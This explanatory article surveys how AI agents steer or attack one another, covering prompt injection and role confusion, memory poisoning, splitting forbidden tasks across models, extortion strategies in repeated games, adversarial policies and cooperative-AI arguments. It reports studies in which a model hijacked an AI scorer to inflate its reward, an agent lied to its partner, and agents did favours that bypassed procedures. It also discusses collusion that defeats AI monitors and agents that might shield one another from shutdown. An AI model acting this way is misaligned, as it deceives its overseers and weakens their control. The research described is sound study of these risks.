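# AI systems that attack other AI systems, and whether cooperation between AIs would be safer

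## What it means for one AI to steer another, and for AIs to cooperate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages, to complete a task. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Several agents that can affect one another make up a multi-agent system, whether or not they share a goal or an owner. Examples include two shopping assistants bidding for the same concert ticket and a team of coding agents at one company.

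AI agents that share a system can change each other's behaviour. One agent can persuade another, leave text where the other will read it, or make one choice more rewarding than the alternatives. Steering in this broad sense need not be hostile. For example, a supervising model steers a coding agent when it tells the agent to stop deleting files. But being open to such influence also leaves an agent open to attack. Some people hope that cooperation between AI systems would reduce this and other dangers. Others fear that cooperating systems would side with each other against the people they work for.

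### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop runs roughly like this:

1. Ordinary software assembles a long text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else, and adds descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the conversation so far. All of this together is the model's context.
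2. The model writes a continuation. Part of it may be a tool call, meaning a request to search the web, open a file or send an email.
3. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the enlarged context and continues, until the task is done or something stops it.

A model's context is finite, and models get worse at recalling details from it as it fills up. To work around this, developers have agents write notes to a file and read them later, or summarise a long history and start afresh from the summary. An agent can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and return a digest of one or two thousand. In each case, text that a model wrote earlier becomes input for a model later. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026),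 the company's coding agent now saves memories automatically, where users once had to add them by hand. A misleading sentence that gets into a memory file can return to the context days later with no trace of who wrote it.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell an instruction from other text

If a programmer sets up a database query properly, nothing a customer types into the name field can run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such boundary between commands and data, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may well do so.

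Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model takes it for an instruction. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The injected instruction can be for an action that is harmless in itself, such as approving a CV, but it comes from someone who has no authority to instruct the model.

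Developers label the parts of the context to show which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. They also train the model to treat tool output as information, never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, checked whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Then they tested the classifiers on text whose style clashed with its label. The classifiers' results matched the style rather than the label, so text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even when it was labeled as tool output.

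The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, the team reworded attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the style itself causes much of the attacks' success.

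Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and stayed useful. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible, but the proof applies only to models that represent instructions and data in one shared mathematical space, with nothing in the architecture to keep them apart. *ASIDE* (2025) adds a separation to the architecture by rotating the numerical representation of data, so that the same word enters the model differently depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data. Models altered this way scored better on separation even without dedicated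 safety training.

Rotation helps but is imperfect, and someone still has to decide which text counts as data. This is difficult among agents because a message from a fellow agent is often meant as a request to act, and an agent that treated all such messages as data would be useless as a colleague. David C advises planning for failure and limiting what a fooled agent can do. An agent that reads emails from strangers should have only the powers one would give those strangers.

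### Three routes by which one AI can steer another

The most direct way for one AI to steer another is through what the target reads, whether that is a prompt injection, honest persuasion or a lie. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, a news report on a 2026 study, lists instructions hidden in web-page code or image metadata. It also lists a subtler method, which uses emotional or authoritative-sounding content to skew an agent's conclusions without giving it any orders.

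An agent can also steer another, without deceiving it, by changing what it expects to gain or lose. If a seller's agent instantly matches every price cut, cutting prices becomes pointless for its rival, which may stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes friendly versions of this, in which agents pay each other to behave well, and coercive ones, such as hacking a system to restrict its resources. This works only if the target plans ahead or learns from past results, so that consequences affect its choices.

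The remaining route is to tamper with what the target remembers or learns in training. An attacker can plant false documents in a knowledge base that the agent consults, or insert a line into its notes. Hammond and colleagues warn that when agents keep learning from their interactions with others, one agent can secretly poison the data another learns from. This damage outlasts the conversation that caused it. The routes also overlap, since an agent can save text from a web page to its memory.

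### Who or what is behind an attack

When one AI attacks another, the hostile intent may come from a person rather than from either AI. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers split a forbidden task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. When asked for vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while a pair of models sharing the work succeeded 43% of the time.

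In other cases the task itself rewards the attack. Hammond and colleagues told a small language model to write film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When the model had information that another AI would score the reviews, 4% of its attempts included text meant to hijack the scorer, and some of these scored 1,000 on a 10-point scale. When it had information that a human would score them, none of its attempts did. The researchers hadn't told the model to cheat, but they had first trained it on 120 invented documents about how such manipulation works. The experiment therefore shows that a model will use a trick it has learned when doing so raises its score, but it provides little evidence about how often a model would come up with one.

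An AI could also attack other systems because it has hostile goals of its own, which neither its user nor its task supplied. Neither experiment shows this. Hammond and colleagues consider whether groups of agents might develop goals such as self-preservation or the pursuit of power, but they call that discussion speculative.

The three cases can look identical from the outside, since any of them could produce the same malicious message, but they need very different remedies. Safeguards and law enforcement address the malicious user, and a better scoring rule addresses the badly rewarded task, but neither would change an AI's own aims. Making AIs friendlier to one another is also a limited remedy, because it wouldn't stop a person who picks a model without that friendliness.

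### Cooperation, and three ways it goes wrong

Agents cooperate when they act so that each does better than it would if they all pursued their own tasks without regard to one another. Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In the survey's example, two driving models meet an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of yielding to the left. Although each rule was sound, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.

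In the survey's broad sense, conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that they could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. Examples include war and overfishing a lake.

Collusion is cooperation that harms third parties or the people the agents work for, or that the agents hide from them. The standard example is sellers acting together to keep prices high, which pricing software at German petrol stations appears to have learned to do. Collusion matters for AI safety because many plans for controlling powerful AI have one model check another's work, and the check is useless if the two models collude.

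Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating. They do not expect conflict and collusion to decrease in the same way, because those problems come from incentives and could get worse as models become more capable.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model of how sensible choices produce a bad result. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With commonly used numbers, the payoffs are:

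| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is any situation like this, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do.

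The calculation changes when the game is repeated. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and B cooperates until A defects once, then defects forever. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 3/(1 − *d*). If A defects from the start, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. So two agents that expect to keep meeting have a selfish reason to cooperate, provided each can recognise the other and remember what it did.

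Many agents run on the same underlying model. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to some decision theorists, such an agent should cooperate with a near-copy because the copy will probably make the same choice. With the payoffs above, this reasoning favours cooperation when the chance of a matching choice exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Philosophers have not settled whether the reasoning is sound. The objection is that A's choice does not cause B's, and A earns more by defecting whatever B does.

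### Adding the people outside the game

The table above gives payoffs only for the two players. Two invented cases use the same payoffs but also count the effect on other people. In the first, two shops let agents set their prices. If the agents undercut each other, each shop gains 1 and the customers together gain 8. If both agents keep prices high, each shop gains 3 and the customers together gain 2. In the second, delivery robots from two firms share a narrow street. If the robots block each other's loading bays, each firm gains 1 and the public, stuck behind them, gains 1. If they don't, each firm gains 3 and the public gains 4.

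| | Each agent's side | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agents compete | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Pricing agents cooperate | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Delivery agents block each other | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Delivery agents cooperate | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The two cases are the same game for the agents and their owners, so a researcher who recorded only what the agents earned would report the same success in both. But when the agents cooperate, the shoppers lose most of what they had, while the people in the street end up four times better off. Whether AIs cooperate and whether that is safer for people are therefore separate questions.

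Language-model agents already cooperate in harmful ways without being rewarded for it. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with separate goals often did each other favours. Each step was permitted, but together they bypassed the procedure meant to govern the work, and in one set of tests this harmed a team that was not there to object. Rules that kept agents to their own tasks helped more than rules that redirected requests, and penalties for harm reduced the harmful favours without ending cooperation altogether.

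None of this makes cooperation undesirable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a world of many humans and many AIs cannot go well for long without it, because agents pursuing their own interests wear down whatever they share, as the delivery robots do. But its argument also requires that the people affected accept the arrangement and have some control over it, which is not true of the shoppers. It is less clear whether concern between AIs is desirable. An agent that cares how other agents fare might shield them from monitoring or shutdown, or it might be steadier and safer to work with. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises both possibilities but leaves the question open, noting that nobody has yet established a link between such concern and collusion in current models.

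## Game-playing agents that exploit each other, from 2012

Two selfish players who expect to keep meeting have a reason to cooperate, but that reason doesn't determine how they divide the gains. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can use such a strategy to claim the larger share and keep it whatever the other player does. The strategy works best against a player that keeps adjusting its own strategy to raise its score, which is how many game-playing AI systems learn.

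### How extortion works

If player A's choice in each round depends only on what both players did in the previous round, A's strategy consists of four numbers, its chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Press and Dyson proved that player B gains nothing by remembering more than A does, because for every long-memory strategy B could play, some short-memory strategy leads to the same scores.

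Extortion here means a strategy that makes B's best reply one that gives A the larger share. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), A can enforce this relation between the two players' average scores:

(A's score − 1) = χ × (B's score − 1)

The 1 is what each player gets when both defect. χ (chi) is the extortion factor, which A chooses. If χ is 3, A's gain over mutual defection is always three times B's. The table gives the strategy that does this.

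| Last round | A's points | B's points | (A's points − 1) − 3 × (B's points − 1) | Chance that A cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the one before it. Divide each number by 26, then add 1 if A cooperated in the last round. (Any divisor of 13 or more would work, since it keeps all four results between 0 and 1.)

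Press and Dyson proved the relation with determinants, a tool from matrix algebra, and called such strategies "zero-determinant". Simple bookkeeping gives the same result. After a round in which both cooperated, A's chance of cooperating again is 22/26, a drop of 4/26 from what it just did. After a round in which only A cooperated, the drop is 13/26. After a round in which only B cooperated, A's chance rises from 0 to 7/26, and after mutual defection it stays at 0. Over a long game A's overall rate of cooperation settles down, so the drops and rises must cancel. If the four outcomes make up shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* of all rounds, then:

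−4*a* − 13*b* + 7*c* + 0*d* = 0

The left side is also the long-run average of the fourth column, which is (A's average score − 1) − 3 × (B's average score − 1). That average is therefore zero. B's behaviour affects how often each outcome occurs, but the equation holds whatever B does.

If B always cooperates, *b* and *d* are zero, so both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds, and A defects while B cooperates in the other 4/11. B averages 21/11, about 1.91, and A averages 41/11, about 3.73. If B always defects, the equation allows only mutual defection, and both get 1. B does best by cooperating every time, but still scores well below the 3 that mutual cooperation would bring.

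As χ grows, A's best possible score approaches 13/3, but B's approaches 1, which leaves B no reason to cooperate and so limits how greedy A can be.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose B is a program that makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its score. Under A's strategy the two scores rise and fall together, so any change that helps B helps A more. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5, using ten versions of B that differed in how easily they could change each part of their strategy. In all ten cases, A ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and B with 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that a learner always reaches these scores, but none of their many other trials got stuck before reaching them.

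A doesn't need to be good at predicting B or react to B's learning, so, as Press and Dyson point out, A can leave the strategy running unattended. Players that respond to incentives lose to this strategy, but it doesn't work against a player that always defects, because A can get a payoff of only 1 from that player.

A related strategy lets A fix B's average score at any value from 1 to 3, regardless of how B plays, although A cannot fix its own. By slowly switching between versions of this strategy, A could raise B's score whenever B's last 1,000 moves showed a pattern A had chosen. If B learned by adjusting its play to raise its score, it would drift towards that pattern, even if the pattern had nothing to do with the game.

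### Refusing, forgiving and not bending

B's obvious reply is to refuse. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing hurts both players, so it makes sense for B only if A might notice and offer better terms. If A is no longer watching, B lowers its own payoff and gains nothing in return.

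People often resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning that they rewarded cooperation but never scored more than the other player in the long run. Students could earn the most against either kind by cooperating in every round, but they cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs and 34.2% of the time with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

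The extortionate programs still outscored their human partners, but they earned about €0.19 to €0.21 a round, while the generous programs earned about €0.24. Each 10% cut in a student's cooperation cost a strongly extortionate program €0.029 per round and the student €0.011, so the students were giving up money to punish the program. More than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. This protection against extortion comes from caring about fairness, so a learner that optimizes only its own score doesn't have it.

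It also doesn't protect people in every setting. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group had more power and partners were replaceable. The powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortionate players earned less than generous ones until a €10 bonus for earning more than the partner made extortion profitable. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In their other games, attempts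 at extortion ended cooperation. Whether extortion pays therefore depends heavily on the rules of the game, including any reward for earning more than the partner.

Extortion also does badly once everyone uses it. When two extortioners meet, they can satisfy both their equations only by defecting forever, which gives each a payoff of 1. Adami and Hintze (2012) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that more ordinary strategies easily outcompete zero-determinant ones in an evolving population. The exception they found was that zero-determinant players can survive and keep exploiting others if they have extra information that lets them recognise their own kind. That exception could matter for AI agents that run on the same model.

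Generous strategies do much better. They replace the 1 in A's equation with 3, the score for mutual cooperation:

(A's score − 3) = χ × (B's score − 3)

If χ is 3 and B averages 2.5, A, the generous player, averages 1.5, so A takes most of the loss when cooperation breaks down. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players who tended to copy successful strategies. The populations began with extortion and moved towards generosity. In further simulations with the full range of one-round-memory strategies, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Generous players lose to exploiters but do well with each other, and in a population they meet each other often enough to make up for those losses. An agent that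 meets only a single exploiter cannot make up its losses this way.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, describe "unbending" strategies, which counter extortion in a game between just two players. The more an extortioner demands from an unbending player, the lower its own score. Some generous strategies are unbending. Solving the two equations above together, with a factor of 3 for both players, gives the extortioner 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. If the extortioner lowers its factor to 1, the fair value, both get 3. An extortioner that learns from its own score will therefore learn to be fair. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports the same property, with the same payoffs, in a strategy found by machine optimisation.

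But the generous player gives up some of its payoff by holding firm, since giving in would have brought it 1.91. It recovers that loss only if the extortioner adapts. Press and Dyson's extortioner and Chen and Fu's unbending player both win by staying fixed while the other player learns, so the advantage lies with whichever player is able to stop adjusting first.

### Agents that learn to shape other learners

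Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by algebra. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced agents that learn to influence other learners, an approach now called opponent shaping. Ordinary training treats the other player as a fixed part of the world and changes the agent's strategy in whatever direction most raises its score. The paper's method, LOLA, instead changes the strategy to raise the agent's estimated score after the other player's next learning step, taking into account how the agent's own strategy will affect that step.

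Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total scores. Agent 1 then updates its strategy by:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ mean the rates of change as θ₁ and θ₂ vary, respectively, and δ and η set the size of the learning steps. An ordinary learner uses only δ ∇₁V₁. The added term multiplies how much agent 1's score depends on agent 2's strategy by how much a change in agent 1's strategy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

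If agent 1 starts answering defection with defection, agent 2 has more to gain by learning to cooperate, and agent 1 benefits when it does. The added term therefore favours retaliation, even when retaliating gains agent 1 nothing in the current round.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners ended up averaging −1.98 points per round, close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

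When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The learner did worse than the LOLA agent but better than the −1.99 it scored against another ordinary learner. An agent can therefore benefit from being steered, even though the agent steering it gains more. A researcher could see this result as exploitation by comparing only the two final scores, or as cooperation by looking only at their total.

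In the basic version of LOLA, each agent can read the other's parameters, which competitors would normally hide. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to infer the other's strategy from its behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent designed to anticipate a LOLA opponent gained nothing from doing so, but they expected other methods could exploit LOLA.

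Later agents exploited opponents without explicitly modeling them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes agents trained with a 2022 method called model-free opponent shaping. To the researchers' surprise, the agents learned zero-determinant extortion without being programmed to use it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows how extortion can turn into cooperation. The researchers first trained an agent against a varied set of simple fixed strategies, which taught it to infer its partner's strategy during a game and respond to it. They then froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The first agent was exploitable because it still adapted within each game. When the researchers trained two of the extorting agents against each other, each pushed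 the other towards cooperation.

That outcome requires two players with similar power over each other. If one player does not learn, the other can keep exploiting it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a language-model agent trained to earn coins learned to lie about which rock-paper-scissors hand wins. Its partner, GPT-5 nano, was more advanced but was not learning, and it accepted the lie and the unfair split.

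### Steering a learner with messages alone

An opponent shaper plays the game itself, so its moves affect the other player's score. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues asked how much an attacker could do with messages alone. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. The learners practised simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or moving a robot arm to a target. At each step, the attacker added a few numbers to what the learner observed.

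The attacker couldn't hide anything from the learner, change the learner's rewards, or see its actions or parameters. The attacker's messages followed a fixed rule that depended only on the current state of the task. Lu and colleagues compare the attacker to someone who rents a billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data.

To find an effective rule, they ran the attacker alongside a new learner for its entire training, measured the result, adjusted the rule and repeated the process with new learners. For the pole-balancing task, they trained about 8.4 million learners in two hours on four graphics processors. The same procedure could find harmful or helpful rules, depending on the goal they set. The harmful rules made learners perform far worse than learners that received random messages or only zeros, while the helpful rules made them learn faster.

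Lu and colleagues could also take control of a learner after its training. In the robot-arm task, the learner practised reaching for a blue circle while the attacker's messages created false associations between certain numbers and movements. Afterwards, the attacker used those associations in a second set of messages to make the arm reach for a yellow circle instead. Although the attacker had never practised on that particular learner, it did nearly as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly.

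The attack depends on how the learner stores what it has learned. Lu and colleagues proved that messages cannot influence a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state and message, if it starts with no preference between messages. What it learns in one situation never changes its behaviour in another. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, which allows it to generalise but also means that learning in one situation can damage its behaviour in another. Measurements supported this explanation. With hostile messages, what the network learned from early moments of the task interfered with what it learned from later ones, while with helpful messages the two reinforced each other.

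When Lu and colleagues tried an older method, in which the attacker adapted alongside the learner, the learner eventually ignored the messages, even though this attacker had more freedom. The original attacker succeeded because it planned for the learner's whole training. This planning also makes the attack harder to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs to rehearse on many similar learners, which was feasible here because the tasks took little computing power to simulate. As defences, Lu and colleagues suggest removing any input that an outsider could control and watching for unusual inputs after training. They warn that the channels are hard to identify, because the messages depend on the state of the task and so carry real information about it.

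### Strong players that lose to weak ones

An agent can manipulate another agent even when the victim is no longer learning. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that had finished training by self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves. The attacker was another player in the same game. Lu and colleagues explain that such attacks work largely by putting the victim in situations it never met in training. An agent that is very good at beating opponents like itself can still have no sensible response to an unfamiliar one.

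In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they weren't good at Go themselves.

The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Go is purely competitive, so excessive trust cannot explain these defeats. They show that a system's results against ordinary opponents do not reliably predict how it will do against one trained to find its mistakes. Training KataGo to defend against the attack was not a full remedy, as Wang and colleagues found the same core weakness in the retrained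 versions.

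## The argument that AIs on good terms would be safer, from 2019

The game-playing agents that exploited each other had no reason to care how the other player did. Since 2019, several people have proposed making AI systems better partners by improving their skill at finding deals that help both sides, teaching them to prefer negotiation to attack, or getting them to care about one another in a way that might extend to people. Each proposal assumes that AIs would otherwise fight, and that peace between them would be good for people.

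### Why intelligent agents would fight at all

Fighting is wasteful, so it is puzzling that intelligent agents would ever do it. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on conflict between advanced AIs illustrates the puzzle with two countries that dispute a territory. Both trust a simulator that predicts who would win a war. If they let one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory, each has the same chance of getting it as in a war, without the losses of fighting.

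As an invented example, suppose the territory is worth 100, country A would win a war 70% of the time, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. A expects 70 − 20 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 30 − 20 = 10. Any division that gives A between 50 and 90 is better for both than war.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's, would always find such a deal. One part of the series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, builds on political science research about war to list the ways they could fail to find one.

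Private information is one cause of war. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak, in which case A would win a war 70% of the time, or strong, in which case A would win 30% of the time. A weak B will settle for 10, but a strong B expects 50 from a war and won't take less. A can demand 50 and be sure of peace, or demand 90 and risk a war from which it expects 10. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak, it gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 on average by demanding 90, which is more than the 50 it could get safely. So A demands 90, and one time in four this leads to a war that both could have avoided if A had known B's strength.

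B can't solve this by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing. AIs might be able to prove their strength, for example by letting the other side inspect a copy of them. But full disclosure could also reveal a weakness or a secret weapon, so Clifton suggests that the copies could inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

Agents with no secrets may still fight if they can't bind themselves to a deal. If B is growing stronger, A may attack now because B can't credibly promise to be generous later. Replacing the war with a lottery has the same problem. If A would win a war nine times in ten, the two sides could instead roll a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. But if A would go to war anyway after losing the roll, B's overall chance of defeat rises from 90% to 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). Two AIs might avoid this by jointly building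 a successor system whose goal is to carry out the deal.

The ability to make firm commitments can itself cause a war. Two agents may each commit to accepting no less than 60 of the 100 before either learns of the other's commitment, and then they have to fight. More credible commitments could also encourage agents to make threats. Clifton's remedies include a fallback procedure for when commitments clash, and "surrogate goals". An AI with a surrogate goal takes a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to the people it serves. Someone who wants to threaten it can then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody suffers if they carry it out.

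The remaining cause is what the agents value. An agent that likes to see its rival lose will turn down deals that a merely selfish agent would accept. The table uses the original dispute, where A would win 70% of the time, and varies how each side feels about the other.

| Attitude of each side | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful: a loss of 3 to the other is worth 1 | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
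| Indifferent | 50 | 10 | 50 to 90 |
| Friendly: a gain of 3 to the other is worth 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 to 100 |

Friendliness more than triples the range of peaceful deals compared with spite. This is the best argument for wanting AIs to be on good terms, because a wider range leaves more room for each side to misjudge the other's strength. But a friendly B would give up the whole territory rather than fight, and a selfish A that knew this would demand all of it.

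Training can produce spite without anyone intending it. Clifton points out that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can get ahead by hurting the others, even if this lowers its own score. Similarly, extortion became profitable in the human experiments once players earned a bonus for beating their partner. Developers can check for spite by training one set of agents on relative scores and another on absolute scores, then comparing how often agents in each set give up reward to harm an unfamiliar agent.

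As with the pricing agents, a deal that suits both sides can leave out everyone else. The people who live in the territory get nothing in any row of the table.

### Cooperative skill

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a new research field, whose aim is to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They divide the necessary skills into four groups and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

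- Understanding. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication. A car that spots debris on the road should be able to warn the cars behind it.
- Commitment. A driver may make room for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car commits to moving on and not staying in the driver's lane.
- Institutions. A city could set charges for busy roads that leave drivers as a whole better off.

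The same skills matter for larger problems. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Dafoe and colleagues argued that countries had prepared badly partly because they struggled to share information about outbreaks and to make supply promises that would hold in a crisis.

None of these skills requires goodwill. Two entirely selfish agents can avoid a war neither wants if they have better ways to communicate and commit. This makes the proposal attractive to people who disagree about what AIs should value. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, calls more cooperative AI valuable for everyone who wants to influence the long-run future.

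Dafoe and colleagues are more cautious, and give three reasons why cooperative skill could do harm. It can hurt people outside the cooperating group, as when bidders in an auction collude. It can also make agents better at coercion. An agent that understands its partner knows the partner's weak points, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Finally, cooperation often relies on coercion. A contract, for example, works because each party agrees to face punishment for breaking it.

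They still propose, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. One argument is that cooperation helps the cooperators by definition, while harm to others is only a side effect. But the side effect can be larger, as in the example of the two shops, where cooperation between the pricing agents gained the shops 4 in total and cost their customers 6.

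Another argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay about evenly matched. This depends on both sides improving. Gains did not cancel out in Press and Dyson's case, where the extortioner did well because its opponent kept adapting and it did not.

Dafoe and colleagues also appeal to history. Single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, tribes to cities, and cities to states, which suggests that larger cooperative groups outperform smaller, more quarrelsome ones. But they add that competition between groups plausibly drove these changes. If so, many of the groups became cooperative internally partly because they were fighting other groups.

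The argument depends on the gains being widely shared. The hypothesis doesn't cover a case where AIs become much better negotiators and people don't. An experimenter could have AI agents and less skilled people bargain over the same resources, improve only the agents, and record what the people get. The results would support the hypothesis if people got more even in games where the agents could have made a deal without them, and count against it if the combined total rose while people got less.

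Dafoe and colleagues also suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. They give cheap talk as an example, arguing that an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. Lu and colleagues' later experiments count against this, since their learners never learned to ignore the harmful messages.

### Negotiating instead of striking first

In 2025 the blogger Peter McCluskey considered an AI that is slightly ahead of the others and mostly shares human interests. It fears that rival systems with somewhat different goals will soon threaten what it protects, but it isn't sure that it would win a fight now or have a better chance later. McCluskey wants developers to train such an AI to negotiate with its rivals instead of attacking them.

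A small calculation shows why mutual fear is dangerous here. Suppose an AI that strikes now has a 60% chance of winning everything, worth 100, and otherwise gets nothing. If it holds back, it can keep 70 through a settlement, unless its rival strikes first and leaves it with nothing. If *r* is the chance that the rival strikes, holding back is better when:

70 × (1 − *r*) > 60

So *r* has to be below 1/7, or about 14%. The rival makes the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to strike.

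A disposition to negotiate lowers *r* only if the rival has good evidence of it. The proposal therefore depends partly on the ability to disclose information, which Clifton warns early AGIs may lack. They could become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Even if they could build more transparent successors, they might fall behind in the time it took.

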